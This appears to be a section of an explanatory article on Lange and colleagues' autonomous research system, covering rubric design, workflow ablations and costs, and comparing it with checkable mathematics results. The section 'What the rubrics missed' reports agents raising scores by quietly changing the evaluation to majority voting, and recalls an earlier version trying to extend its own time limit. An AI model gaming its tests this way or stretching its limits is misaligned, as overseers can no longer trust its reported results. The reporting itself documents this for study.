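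### Workflow and model strength

Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable autonomous research depends on the workflow as well as the model. The clearest evidence comes from a test of different rubrics for Error Diffusion on handwritten digits. Under a rubric that did not explicitly forbid backpropagation, the best program reached 96.94 per cent accuracy without implementing Error Diffusion, a flaw that could not be detected from the accuracy alone. With an explicit ban, the system implemented the method correctly and reached 97.6 per cent.

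Checking also improved the diagrams made by AutoIllustrate, the system's drawing tool. GPT-6 Astra compared them with human-made diagrams on a scale where 50 means equally good. AutoIllustrate scored 37.5 with its built-in checks and 31.8 without them, while the best version of PaperBanana, a rival tool, scored 25.0.

Other parts of the workflow saved time but did not clearly improve the final result. Lange and colleagues tested them on a program that trains a language model, Qwen2.5-Math, in mathematics through reinforcement learning. Over 50 cycles with Claude Opus 4.7, The Agentic Scientist raised the model's validation accuracy from 52.7 to 71.9 per cent in the best run. On test questions not used in the search, accuracy rose from 47.8 to as much as 68.0 per cent. Most of the improvements combined published techniques with better settings.

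Two workers matched a single worker's best result in less than half the time, but four workers did no better than two. Sharing results between workers also sped up the search but did not significantly change the final scores. Each of these comparisons used three runs per setup. When Lange and colleagues changed both the model and the coding agent, Kimi K3 running in Pi reached scores similar to Claude's for 75 per cent less in fees.

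These experiments compare parts of the workflow, but none compares the whole system with the 2025 version or with an ordinary coding agent on the same task, so the total benefit of the new design is unknown.

### What the rubrics missed

In two of the three Kimi K3 runs, the agent raised its score by changing the test. The original program had Qwen2.5-Math answer each question once, but the agent had it answer several times and counted the most common answer, which increases accuracy even without better training. Agents also changed the evaluation in some of the Claude runs without shared results.

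The instructions asked for a better training algorithm but did not explicitly require the evaluation to stay the same. The scoring program did not flag the change and no rubric covered it, so the researchers found it only when they inspected the programs by hand. They compare it to the 2024 version's attempts to extend its own time limit. Codex made the opposite mistake, following the instructions so literally that it never tuned the settings after changing the algorithm.

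Checking can be far more complete in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, and withdrew three for errors less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without a formalised proof, which is a proof written as code that a computer can check. The computer accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. An empirical machine learning paper has no equivalent check. Rerunning its code can confirm a number, but not that the experiment tested the hypothesis or that the baseline was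 fair. Selection is also less of a problem in mathematics. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, whereas the best result from 4,000 experiments may be due to luck.
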